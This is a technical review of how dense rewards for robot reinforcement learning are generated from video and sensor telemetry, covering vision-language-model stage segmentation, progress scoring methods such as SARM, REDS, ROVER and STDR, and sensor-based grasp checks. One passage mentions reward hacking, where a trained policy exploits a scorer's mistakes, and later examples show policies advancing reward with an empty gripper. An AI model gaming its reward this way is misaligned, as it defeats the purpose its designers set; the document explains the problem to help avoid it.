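# Generating dense rewards for robot reinforcement learning from video and telemetry without human labels

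## Dense rewards and why robots need them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a number for how well the attempt went, and an algorithm then changes the program so that whatever preceded a high number happens more often. In a board game, the rules provide the number because they settle who won. A robot arm clearing a table has sensors for joint angle and motor current, but none of their readings show whether the table is clear, so the number has to come from another source. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), it usually comes from people who label attempts by hand or from formulas that people tune through long trial and error, and this dependence on people has greatly limited reinforcement learning on real robots. Alternatively, a model can compute the number from the robot's video and, in some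 systems, its sensor readings too.

The policy is the program being trained, and it turns the robot's observations into actions. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), for instance, the policy receives camera images, joint angles and a written instruction, and outputs seven numbers, six to move and turn the hand and one for the gripper. Telemetry is the record from the robot's own sensors. It includes joint angles and can also include gripper opening, motor current, force and touch. A trajectory, which many papers call an "episode" or "rollout", is the full record of one attempt, with images, telemetry and actions over time. A demonstration is a trajectory that shows the task being carried out, usually by a person steering the robot.

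At each step *t* the policy earns a reward $r_t$. Training aims at the largest return, which the introductory tutorial OpenAI's *Part 1* writes as a discounted sum:

$$R = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. With γ = 0.95 per second, a reward of 1 after 16 seconds adds 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44 to the return. The same reward after 10 seconds adds 0.60, so a quicker attempt scores higher. The value of a moment is the expected return from then on under a given policy.

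### When the only reward comes at the end

A sparse reward is given only when the task is completed, while a dense reward is given at every step, or at many steps, of an attempt. The distinction depends on how much information the rewards provide rather than how many there are. *π*0.6* (2025), which trains a robot policy on its own attempts, sets the reward at −1 for every step before the last, 0 for a successful last step and a large penalty for a failed one. The −1 is the same whatever the arm does, so it doesn't indicate whether the attempt is going well, and the paper rightly describes the reward as sparse.

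To illustrate the problem with sparse rewards, suppose a robot must put a red cube in a bowl, and a successful recording lasts 20 seconds. The progress score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the task is complete.

| Stage | Time | Progress at the end of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | 0–6 s | 0.3 |
| Grasp | 6–8 s | 0.5 |
| Carry | 8–14 s | 0.8 |
| Release | 14–16 s | 1.0 |
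| Retreat | 16–20 s | 1.0 |

Retreating adds nothing, since the cube is already in the bowl.

Suppose an untrained policy gets through each of the first four stages one time in ten, provided it got through the stage before. Its chance of completing the whole task is then 1 in 10,000. A thousand attempts take five and a half hours, not counting the time to put the cube back, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, every attempt earns 0, whether the robot dropped the cube beside the bowl or never moved, so the rewards provide no basis for favoring one action over another.

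Now suppose the robot is rewarded for progress instead. One attempt in ten reaches the cube and earns 0.3, so a hundred attempts yield about ten that score higher than the rest. If ten good examples are enough to make a stage reliable (a generous assumption), each stage adds about 100 attempts, and the policy masters all four in about 400, a little over two hours. Under the sparse reward, all four stages must succeed in the same attempt, so their odds multiply, and collecting ten full successes would take about 100,000 attempts, or 23 days of uninterrupted motion.

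Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, built a minimal version of this problem. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward stays at −1 until the row matches a target. Forty bits have about a trillion arrangements, and beyond that length a standard algorithm will never receive any reward other than −1. In their test, DQN, then a widely used algorithm, solved the task only up to 13 bits. This toy problem disappears if the reward is minus the squared distance to the target, which for bits is minus the number of wrong bits, because each flip then immediately raises or lowers the reward.

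The same sharp threshold appears outside robotics. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in a puzzle world and found that, when the right action was rare, a run learned it everywhere or not at all. Training handled attempts in groups, and the expected number of groups that included a success with the right action, calculated beforehand, predicted whether a run would learn it. When that number was about 35, the run was as likely to learn the action as not. The threshold changed with the learning rate and model size, so 35 can't be used to estimate how many successes a robot arm needs.

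Sparse rewards are easy to define and do not push the robot towards an inferior solution, as *What, not how* (2020), a paper on an insertion task, points out. However, they give the robot no useful feedback before it completes the task. On a simulated robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results from sparse rewards than from distance-based ones by replaying each failed attempt as though the place where the object ended up had been the target. This method requires the object's exact position, which a simulator provides. For their pick-and-place task, they also started half the attempts from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper, though they later found a way to do without this. *Learning by Playing* (2018) kept the sparse reward for tasks such as opening a box and placing a block inside, but added simple auxiliary rewards for controlling the robot's own sensor readings.

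Pre-training by imitation can also make a sparse reward sufficient. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) uses a sparse success reward and credits strong pre-training on demonstrations for making this work. A policy that already succeeds one time in three produces about 33 successes to learn from in a hundred attempts. But pre-training is not always enough. In simulation, *Where Success Breaks* (2026) trained π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model (a model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions). When the object's starting position was random, training with a success-or-failure reward did not converge reliably, while training with a graded reward converged faster and reached a higher success rate.

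Lee and colleagues trained models to score whole videos of simulated attempts, either as success or failure or with one of two kinds of progress score, and then used those scores to improve policies on three tasks. The policies learned faster from the progress scores than from the models' success-or-failure labels, but the simulator's exact success signal did slightly better than either kind of progress score. The experiment shows that a model's progress scores make a more useful reward than its success-or-failure labels. It doesn't test rewards at every step, because each attempt received only one score.

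### Where the reward comes from

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, groups rewards by whether a person writes them as functions of measured state, a model learns them from examples of people's judgments, or a pretrained model generates them.

A hand-written reward is a formula over quantities that the robot or simulator can measure. For the cube, it might subtract the distances from gripper to cube and from cube to bowl, then add a bonus once the cube is in the bowl and the gripper is open. Such formulas quickly get long. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier project whose cost function for stacking one brick on another had five terms that each needed careful weighting. Some goals can't be expressed this way at all. Cleanliness, for example, can't be calculated from positions as distance can.

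Some systems learn the reward from people's examples instead of using a formula. *Physical AI* describes two such systems. HIL-SERL trains a classifier to recognise success and adds examples wherever the classifier errs. PEBBLE learns a graded reward from people's comparisons between pairs of attempts. People can recognise success without having to define it, but they must do this again for each new task.

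A generated reward comes from a model that scores recordings of the robot's attempts, so no person has to score them. The model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text or a similarity score. Training on internet-scale data gives a VLM some ability to judge many tasks, so the same model can score "put the red cube in the bowl" and "fold the towel" without anyone writing a separate formula for each. VLM-RM, an early system, uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well a camera image matches a description. Eureka falls between hand-written and generated rewards because a language model writes the reward formula, using the simulator's code and a task description.

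For robots outside a simulator, the most relevant process begins with cameras and sensors recording an attempt. A VLM takes the recording and the task description and divides the attempt into stages, each with its own intermediate result, such as a firm grasp. A model then assigns a progress score to each moment, using either video alone or video and telemetry together. A formula converts the scores into rewards, most simply by giving a positive reward for each rise in progress and a negative one for each fall (potential-based shaping is the careful version of this). A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher return, and the new policy produces recordings for the next round. Many systems skip the division into stages, and some score recordings only after the attempt has ended. Every version carries a risk, noted in *Physical AI*, that a model that is accurate on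 existing recordings may score the new behaviour produced by training inaccurately. That behaviour can include reward hacking, where a policy gets more reward by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

### What question a score answers

Two models may both return 0.7 for the same video and mean different things by it. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods into five families by the question that the output answers. The cube recording at second 10, a third of the way through the carry, shows the difference:

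| Family | Question | Answer at second 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 0.6, if progress rises evenly within a stage |
| Relative | Which is better? | Second 10 is ahead of second 7 |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it in, and what is still to come? | Carrying; six seconds until the cube is in the bowl |
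| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Not done, 0.6, and ahead of second 7 |

The temporal-value family also includes estimates of expected return, which depend on both the policy and the scene. Suppose the cube slips at second 12 and lands on the table. Absolute progress should drop from 0.7 to about 0.3, because the robot has to grasp again. Expected return may change little if this policy nearly always recovers a dropped cube, but may fall sharply if it never does. The families also differ in how they treat speed. With the cube in the same place, a slow, correct attempt has made the same progress as a fast one but has more seconds left before it finishes.

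Relative scores carry the least information on their own. A model that learned from comparisons can rank one attempt above another, but the size of the gap between their scores means little, and both attempts may have failed. Such a ranking is enough to pick the best of ten recordings. Training a policy on per-step rewards requires much more, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the model overrates. Liang and colleagues conclude that the more strongly training optimizes for a score, the more accurate the score must be, and none of the models in their benchmark was good enough for per-step training.

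### What "without human labels" leaves in

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how much people contribute to the training data. In human-driven methods, people score recordings or mark them up directly. In human-in-the-loop methods, people supply a few marks or check a model's marks, and software fills in the rest. Fully automated methods use no human annotation of individual recordings. Only these methods qualify as "without human labels", which strictly means that no person scores, ranks, flags or divides any individual recording used to train either the reward model or the policy.

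Many methods with dense automatic scores fail this test. If a person marks the five stage endings in the cube recording and a script interpolates between them at ten scores per second, all 200 scores depend on five human labels. *π*0.6* trains a model to estimate the steps remaining until success at every moment of an attempt, but each attempt must first be labelled as a success or failure. Correcting a VLM's proposed stage boundaries by hand is also labelling, though it takes less work, and Zhang and colleagues warn that occasional checks can miss systematic errors.

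The most common automatic way to get dense rewards from demonstrations is to treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. This scores every frame without anyone labeling individual frames, but it still depends on people to steer the robot and to keep the successful recordings and discard the rest. That selection amounts to one success label per recording, even if nobody typed it in.

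Other inputs concern the task rather than any recording, and even the strict definition allows them. People write the task description or supply a picture of the goal, and they design the prompt, the list of permitted stage names and any templates that software uses to generate training examples. When a simulator supplies the labels, a person has usually programmed the success conditions. An off-the-shelf VLM needs no demonstrations or extra training, but it still needs an instruction and a prompt, and its raw output often needs a threshold or rescaling before it can serve as a reward.

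## Splitting a robot recording into stages with a vision-language model

Scoring the cube recording by stages requires knowing that the grasp ended at second 8 and the carry at second 14. A person can mark those times while watching the video, or a VLM can propose them. For the VLM to do this, software samples frames from the video, the VLM lists the sub-tasks and gives each one a start and end time, and a person or program checks the result.

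### From video to stage times

At 30 frames per second, the 20-second cube recording contains 600 images, many of them nearly identical. Sampling one frame per second leaves 20, which take far less computation to process, but a stage boundary could then lie anywhere in the second between two frames. That uncertainty matters much more for a two-second grasp than for a six-second carry.

In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) got poor results when they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the sub-tasks and time them in a single request. Two requests in sequence worked better. In the first, the VLM receives the instruction and only the first frame of the video. It points to up to eight objects, works out where they are, and lists the motions the task requires. It needs the frame because the same instruction can require different stages.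 For example, putting a bowl in the top drawer takes an extra stage if the drawer is closed. In the second request, the VLM receives the whole video and this list, and returns a time range for each sub-task it finds. The prompt contains three solved examples and a rule to merge approaching with grasping, and placing with releasing. Under that rule, the cube's six-second approach would become part of the grasp.

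Kuramshin and colleagues judged the improvement by eye and give no figure for how far the times were off. They split 82 combinations of scene and instruction from LIBERO-100, a simulated benchmark, into 146 sub-tasks. They labelled five demonstrations per task and report 570 trajectories in total, although five for each of 82 tasks would make only 410. They used the segments as extra examples for imitation, not as rewards. On single-goal tasks that paired familiar instructions with new scenes, adding the segments raised the success rate of one policy, Octo, from 7% to 27%. The rate for another, π0-FAST, went from 28% to 31%, a change well within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence about timing, because a policy can probably learn from a segment that starts a second late.

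One request can be enough if it includes more guidance. *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3-VL-32B the entire video, written guidelines and a few solved examples from other tasks. The VLM divides the whole video into segments and marks each one as safe to speed up or not. These segments set the robot's speed rather than its reward, but the experiments show that bad timing can lower the success rate. On a plug-insertion task, policies trained on the segments succeeded 63% of the time. The rate fell to 48% without the solved examples, and to 32% with neither the examples nor the guidelines. In that last case, the VLM still put the events in the right order, but it typically ended each sub-task too early, so the robot sped up while it was still grasping. With the full prompt but a smaller VLM, the success rate was 47%, and the VLM failed to find the frame in which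 the robot finished handling an object.

Long videos are slower to process but still manageable. VOLT segmented 250 demonstrations, the longest averaging about 1,000 frames, in 32 minutes on one GPU, or under eight seconds each. Ten recordings of more than 3,500 frames each, from the DROID collection of real robot data, took 12.5 minutes, or 75 seconds each. At around 3,000 frames, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues recommend dropping frames or cutting the video into chunks that the VLM can process in parallel. But a chunk that begins in the middle of the carry doesn't show the grasp, so software would have to rejoin any stage that crosses a cut.

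A program can easily check that the VLM's time ranges are in order, don't overlap, cover the video and include every sub-task on the list, but these checks don't confirm that the gripper was holding the cube at second 8. STDR, one of the methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues, adds a separate check of the grasp after a VLM has segmented the demonstration. Gripper readings are another way to check.

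### From stages to a progress score

A stage number by itself produces a staircase. The cube attempt would gain something at seconds 6, 8, 14 and 16, and nothing in between. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, fill in the steps by adding progress within the stage:

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\tau_t, \qquad \tau_t = \frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

Here *k* is the current stage, which runs from time $s_k$ to $e_k$, and $\tau_t$ is the fraction of it that has passed. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the stage's share of the whole task, and $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the weights of all earlier stages.

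The cube's five stages have weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. At second 10 the robot is in the third stage, the carry, which runs from second 8 to second 14, so τ = (10 − 8)/6 = 1/3. The two earlier stages contribute 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6.

Those weights are a designer's choice. Chen and colleagues compute theirs from the data instead, as the average fraction of a recording that each stage occupies:

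$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{L_{1,k}}{T_1} + \frac{L_{2,k}}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{L_{M,k}}{T_M}\right)$$

where $L_{i,k}$ is the length of stage *k* in recording *i*, $T_i$ is the length of that recording, and *M* is the number of recordings. For the cube recording alone, this gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The score would then be only 0.8 with the cube already in the bowl, and the robot would earn the remaining 0.2 by moving its arm away. Leaving the retreat off the list of stages solves that problem, but duration is still a poor guide to difficulty: the grasp, which is probably the hardest part, counts for a third as much as the approach.

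The formula is meant to replace a simpler label, the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. Chen and colleagues found that this fraction could range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the same state, such as a fully flattened T-shirt, because some people needed many more motions than others to flatten the shirt. Similarly, if a second person takes 16 seconds to approach the cube and the recording lasts 30 seconds, the grasp is complete at 18/30 = 0.6 instead of 8/20 = 0.4. The stage formula gives 0.5 in both cases. Within a stage, however, the label still depends on elapsed time, so it keeps rising if the demonstrator pauses halfway to the bowl.

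### Recognizing the stage during an attempt

The formula requires the end time of the current stage, which isn't known while an attempt is still running. A scorer therefore has to estimate the stage, and the progress within it, from the video so far.

On a long task, judging progress within a stage is often easier than judging progress towards the final goal. The cube doesn't move for the first eight seconds of the cube recording, so progress is clear from comparing the gripper with the cube but barely visible from comparing the cube with a picture of the finished task. Liang and colleagues point out that judging each stage separately also prevents an early success from using up most of the score. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) give an example from furniture assembly, where earlier reward models overvalued picking up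 a table leg and neglected inserting and tightening it. Separate judgments also make it easier to detect a setback within a stage.

REDS treats the stage number as the true reward and trains a model to minimize the EPIC distance between its predicted reward and that number. EPIC distance ignores differences between rewards, such as scale, that don't change which policy is best. Because the stage number is constant within each stage, a second training term makes later moments of a demonstration score higher than earlier ones. A third term brings the representation of each video clip close to that of the text describing its stage. During a new attempt, REDS picks the stage whose description best matches the recent video and computes a reward for that stage.

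REDS can take its stage labels from a VLM, but in the experiments they came from the benchmark's own code for Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks, and from human annotators for FurnitureBench, a set of real assembly tasks. Training on demonstrations alone left the reward model vulnerable to behavior absent from them, so Kim and colleagues used the model to train a policy, collected the policy's imperfect attempts, and retrained the reward model on both the demonstrations and the attempts. An automatic rule labelled the attempts. If the match between video and description fell below the lowest level that successful demonstrations had needed, the rule marked the stage as failed and assigned the rest of the attempt to that stage.

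On the real table-leg task, with 300 demonstrations, 150 practice attempts using REDS raised the average number of completed sub-tasks from 1.10 to 2.45. DrS, another stage-based method, improved only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person supplied the current stage throughout. REDS also outperformed hand-written rewards on some simulated tasks. It had trouble with subtle changes, such as a leg turning as the robot screwed it in, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may confuse stages that look alike and have similar descriptions.

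SARM uses a separate model to recognize stages, which takes camera images and joint positions and outputs a probability for each stage. A second model receives the chosen stage and estimates τ, and the formula combines the stage and τ. Human annotators produced all the stage labels by watching the recordings and marking where each sub-task began and ended. They used a detailed list of stages for 200 T-shirt recordings and a coarser one for another 500. Chen and colleagues discarded recordings that lacked any of the listed stages or contained serious mistakes.

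On held-out demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND, which learns from elapsed time, and 0.036 for REDS. This comparison favors SARM because the correct answers come from the same stage formula that produced its training labels. A test on 36 real robot attempts is more convincing. SARM correctly sorted 35 of them into successful, partly successful and failed, while ReWiND correctly sorted 27. Chen and colleagues then used SARM's scores to give more weight to the parts of demonstrations that made progress. A policy trained this way folded a crumpled shirt in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 using ReWiND's scores and 0 using ordinary imitation of the same data. The policy was trained by weighted imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so it could not discover errors in the scores through trial and error.

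SARM needs new stage labels for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as pouring and pulling, plus a class for everything else. The training examples come from 200 hours of annotated recordings of 100 tasks, so SARM2 can reuse labels across tasks but still needs them. A classifier uses about the last six seconds of video and joint positions to identify the action, which determines which parts of a second network estimate the value.

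SARM2 also drops the stage-plus-progress formula. Its target is the negative of the fraction of the recording that remains, −(*T* − *t*)/*T*. This equals *t*/*T* − 1, which is the elapsed-time label that SARM was designed to avoid, shifted down by one. The completed cube grasp would have a target of −0.6 in the 20-second recording and −0.4 in the 30-second one. Stage recognition still reduced the error on held-out demonstrations from 0.034 to 0.020, but both errors are relative to a target that depends on the demonstrator's speed.

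SARM2's rewards were used for reinforcement learning. People first annotated about 100 attempts by an early policy so that the reward model could adapt to the robot's own behavior. After three rounds of practice, success at folding crumpled shorts rose from 4 of 12 trials to 8 of 12. When the only reward was a success flag that a person recorded at the end of each attempt, success fell to 2 of 12. Twelve trials are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

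*ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) needs neither training nor stage labels. It prompts an off-the-shelf VLM with an instruction and worked examples, and the VLM goes through the video frame by frame, writing a description and a progress estimate for each one. When the VLM identifies a new sub-task, the program starts a separate line of reasoning that contains only the sub-task's description and the latest frame. The method is recursive, so a sub-task can contain further sub-tasks. Once a sub-task is complete, only its last frame and description return to the line of reasoning above. The VLM processes at most three frames at once: the first frame of the current sub-task, the previous frame and the new one. Computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the video, rather than quadratically as in methods that keep every frame in context.

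ROVER scores each sub-task from 0 to 100, divides the score by the number of sub-tasks, and adds the result to the total so far. This is the stage formula with equal weights. It works for a finished recording, but if the VLM discovers sub-tasks as it goes, their number isn't known until the end, so a reward during the attempt would need a fixed plan or later rescaling.

Schroeder and colleagues tested ROVER on 543 simulated videos of 27 kitchen tasks, including deliberately disturbed attempts. Methods that score the whole task in one context did reasonably well when the robot performed well. When it performed poorly, their scores strayed far from the true progress, and their descriptions were wrong most often when the context exceeded ten frames. Some of ROVER's advantage comes from looking at fewer frames. The three-frame window alone matched or beat the best existing prompting method on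 short tasks such as switching on an appliance, and splitting the task into stages helped further on tasks with many steps, such as moving objects from place to place.

### Where stages go wrong

A small timing error can shift a reward to the wrong action. Suppose the VLM marks the end of the cube grasp at second 7 instead of second 8. The errors in the VOLT experiment were also too early. The labeled grasp then lasts one second and the labeled carry lasts seven.

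| Second | Correct score | Score with the early boundary | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the reward is the rise in progress, the reward from second 6 to second 7 should be 0.10 but is 0.20. Over the next second, when the gripper secures the cube, it should also be 0.10 but is only 0.04. A reward model trained on many such labels would treat a gripper positioned around the cube as a finished grasp. An average error would hardly reveal the problem, since the mean squared error over the whole recording is about 0.0006, roughly a fifteenth of SARM's error on T-shirts.

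Choosing the wrong stage causes a larger error in the score than misplacing a stage's boundary. If a scorer mistakes the carry at second 10 for the release, the score jumps from 0.6 to at least 0.8, whatever the estimate of progress within the stage. That estimate is likely to be wrong too, since the model computes it for a stage the robot isn't in.

Retries can be mislabeled when each sub-task can have only one time range. Suppose the cube slips at second 12, the gripper is back at the cube by second 15, and the robot reaches the bowl at second 20. If the VLM labels seconds 8 to 20 as a single carry, the score at second 15 is 0.5 + 0.3 × 7/12, or about 0.68. The correct score is 0.3, because the cube is on the table and the robot has not yet grasped it again. Allowing stages to repeat would fix this label. The rule in REDS makes the opposite mistake, because once it marks a stage as failed,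 it keeps the rest of the attempt in that stage even if the robot recovers.

A robot can also skip a stage legitimately. When unloading dishes, it may pass a plate from one arm to the other or place it directly. With fixed weights, skipping the handover makes the score jump by that stage's share, although the robot has done no extra work. SARM correctly sorted 30 of 36 attempts at this task, fewer than for T-shirts, though the variety of dishes and rack positions may also have contributed to the errors. Unnecessary stages distort scores too. Under ROVER's equal weights, the score after a finished grasp is 2/4 = 0.5 in a four-stage plan, but only 2/5 = 0.4 if the VLM adds a pointless stage at the end.

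The hardest error to detect is a plan for the wrong task. Liang and colleagues warn that a faulty decomposition can produce a smooth score for the wrong procedure. One of the solved examples in Kuramshin and colleagues' prompt has this flaw. The instruction is to put a white mug on the left plate, but the list of sub-tasks and the times in the sample answer are for moving it to the right plate. If the VLM planned for a blue cube when the instruction named the red one, a robot that put the blue cube in the bowl would complete every stage in order. The time ranges would pass every format check, and the score would rise steadily to 1.

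## What telemetry adds to video

As the gripper closes on the cube, it can hide the cube from the camera just when a scorer must determine whether the grasp worked. The robot's sensors measure parts of the grasp directly. Software can add their readings to a VLM's prompt, use them to find or check stage boundaries, or build them into the reward.

### What the sensors measure

Gripper opening is the distance between the fingers. If the cube is 4 cm wide, the fingers stop 4 cm apart when they hold it and close completely when they miss. Motor current rises when the fingers push against the cube, but also when they miss it and push against each other, so current alone doesn't show whether the grasp succeeded. A force sensor at the wrist detects contact with the table and, after the lift, the weight of the cube. Touch sensors on the fingertips detect pressure, sideways force and slip, which *TaRL*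 (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes as difficult to infer from images. Joint velocity shows when the arm pauses, which often happens between stages.

Suppose the gripper comes down just in front of the cube, blocking the camera's view of it, and closes on nothing. The arm then lifts, moves to the bowl and opens its fingers on schedule. A scorer that relies on the arm's motion gives 0.5 at second 8 and 0.8 at second 14, although the correct score never exceeds 0.3. The camera may later show the cube still on the table, but the measured gap between the fingers shows the miss as soon as they close.

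| Reading | Red cube held | Nothing held | Blue cube held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper opening | 4 cm | 0 cm | 4 cm |
| Motor current while squeezing | High | High | High |
| Fingertip pressure | Yes | Yes, if the fingertips touch | Yes |
| Extra load at the wrist after lifting | Yes | No | Yes |

If the two cubes have the same size and weight, none of these readings can tell them apart. Only the camera shows the color.

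### Matching readings to images

Software has to match each sensor reading with the image from the same moment. A camera might record 30 images per second while a force sensor takes 500 readings, so the software timestamps both using a shared clock and groups the readings that arrived since the previous image. That makes about 17 readings per image, or 500 if the VLM receives only one image per second. Keeping only the last of the 500 would probably miss a slip that lasted a twentieth of a second, but the minimum, maximum and average would still reflect it.

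Images also take time to expose and transmit. If they arrive 0.2 seconds late and the software timestamps them on arrival, the log may pair a closed gripper with a picture of open fingers. One way to measure the delay is to close the gripper once and compare when the movement starts in the video and in the telemetry.

Even well-aligned data loses detail when a model samples it sparsely. Chen and colleagues recorded cameras and joint angles together 30 times per second, but SARM's input contains the first frame and eight later ones spaced a second apart. TaRL uses 16 moments spread evenly over the attempt so far, which puts them about a second apart by second 16 of the cube attempt. A brief spike in force can fall between two samples, though a dropped cube would still change later readings.

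### Readings in the prompt

In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025) wrote a robot's measurements of its own joints and hand (proprioception) as text and gave them to GPT-4V, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2023. They took one image every 20 steps from simulated recordings and paired each with 14 numbers: seven joint angles, the gripper opening, and six values for the hand's position and orientation. The prompt explained the numbers and included a worked example. The model captioned each image, summarized the captions in groups of five, then wrote one instruction for the whole recording.

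To find stages, a separate language model turned each image caption into a vector, and software placed a boundary wherever the similarity between consecutive captions fell below a threshold.

The test used 22 recordings that people made by steering the simulated robot: ten of opening a door and twelve of putting a cereal box into one of four bins. Adding the readings increased the average length of the final captions from 25.2 to 35.45 words, and more of the captions gave the direction of movement or the correct bin. The readings made no difference to whether the door captions identified the object and action. The prompt also told the VLM to refer to the joint and hand data, so some of the extra detail may come from that instruction.

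Adding the readings also produced more stage boundaries, often where the gripper opened or closed. Suzuki and colleagues considered these boundaries more accurate, but they judged them by eye and chose the threshold themselves. Differences in wording sometimes created false boundaries, and the VLM had trouble with small changes over time. They didn't train a policy or calculate rewards, so the study is only weak evidence that putting readings in a prompt would improve a progress score.

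A trained scorer can learn from examples what the readings mean. Chen and colleagues tested SARM on T-shirt folding with and without joint positions. They called the benefit fairly modest and concluded that the images already contained most of the relevant information. The column headings in their results table appear to be swapped, because the figures listed for the version without joint positions match those given elsewhere for the standard model, which uses joint positions. If so, adding joint positions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.010 to 0.009 but raised the number of real attempts sorted correctly from 31 to 35 out of 36. If the headings are right, joint positions made the model worse.

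### Sensor events as stage boundaries

*ReinboT* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) divides recordings into stages without a VLM. It treats near-zero joint velocities and changes in the gripper's state as signs of a new stage. On the cube recording, this rule would probably place boundaries near seconds 6, 8, 14 and 16, and it might add another if the person steering the robot paused halfway to the bowl. The rule doesn't name the stages, and it would mark the same kind of boundary if the gripper closed on nothing.

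*STARE-VLA* (2025) uses distance instead. In its simulated tasks, the reach stage ends and the grasp stage begins when the gripper is closer to the object than the object's width (4 cm for the cube). Joint angles give the gripper's position, but the object's position has to come from the simulator. On a real robot, it would have to be estimated from camera images.

A sensor could also verify a grasp before the score advances. For the cube, the rule might require a gripper opening between 3 and 5 cm for half a second. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows through experiments with STDR why such a check matters, although STDR's check uses camera images rather than gripper readings.

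STDR starts with 30 successful demonstrations per task, which a VLM splits into stages. As in SARM, one network recognizes the stage and another estimates progress within it. Until the task succeeds, the reward is the stage formula with equal weights. A successful state gets a reward of 1, so the method also needs a success signal. For tasks that involve grasping, a small network uses the image features to predict whether the grip is stable, and the stage stays at "grasp" until it is.

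When Yang and colleagues removed this check from two simulated tasks, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a secure grip. The trained robot often set off with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. In the five-stage cube task, an empty grasp would raise the reward from below 0.4 to at least 0.4, and moving the empty gripper to the bowl would raise it further.

The visual grasp check may not be enough. On two simulated tasks that involved pulling or pushing a cube, policies trained with STDR succeeded about 95% of the time, as did policies trained with hand-written rewards that used the simulator's true state. When the robot had to pick the cube up, the success rate was 63% with STDR and 96% with the hand-written reward. Picking is harder in other ways too, so the grasp check may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues suggest adding joint readings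 and touch in future work, but they did not test either.

*DenseReward* (2026) also judges grasps from images. Its model outputs a reward and, when the reward has just dropped, a one-word label for the cause. Missed grasps, collisions and fallen objects have separate labels. For the cube, the measured gripper opening alone would identify a missed grasp.

### Sensor terms in the reward

ReinboT puts telemetry into the reward formula itself. Its reward is a weighted sum of four factors:

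$$r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + w_3r_3 + w_4r_4$$

The first factor measures how close the robot is to its next sub-goal, which is the state at the next boundary found by the velocity-and-gripper rule:

$$r_1 = e^{-D_s} + e^{-D_o} + e^{S} + e^{M}$$

$D_s$ is the mean squared difference between the robot's measurement of its own state and the same measurement at the sub-goal. Only this term uses telemetry. The others compare the current camera image with the one at the sub-goal. $D_o$ is the mean squared difference between their pixel values, *S* measures how similar their visual structure is, and *M* measures how well their distinctive points match. The published formula doesn't show the minus signs, but without them the first two terms would reward the robot for being far from the sub-goal.

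The second factor is the number of the current segment divided by the total number of segments, $r_2 = n(s_t)/N$. If the cube recording has five segments, $r_2$ stays at 3/5 throughout the carry. The third factor penalizes fast or jerky movement:

$$r_3 = -|\dot q|^2 - |\ddot q|^2 - |a_{t-1}-a_t|^2 - |a_{t-2}-2a_{t-1}+a_t|^2$$

The first two terms use joint velocity $\dot q$ and acceleration $\ddot q$, and the last two use changes in the commanded action *a*. This factor contains no information about progress, and a robot that never moves gets the highest possible value, 0. The fourth factor, $r_4$, is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so every recording needs a success flag.

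ReinboT uses these rewards to label existing recordings. It learns from the labeled recordings to predict the highest return that appears achievable, and it chooses actions to reach that return. As in the SARM experiments, the policy never learns by trial and error using the reward, so its training can't expose errors in the formula.

The main test used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot receives five instructions in a row. The training data combined a small set of demonstrations paired with instructions, more than 20,000 human-steered recordings without instructions, and more than 10,000 trajectories collected with an existing policy, including failures. ReinboT completed 2.26 of the five instructions on average, compared with 1.36 for GR-1, an imitation method trained on the same data.

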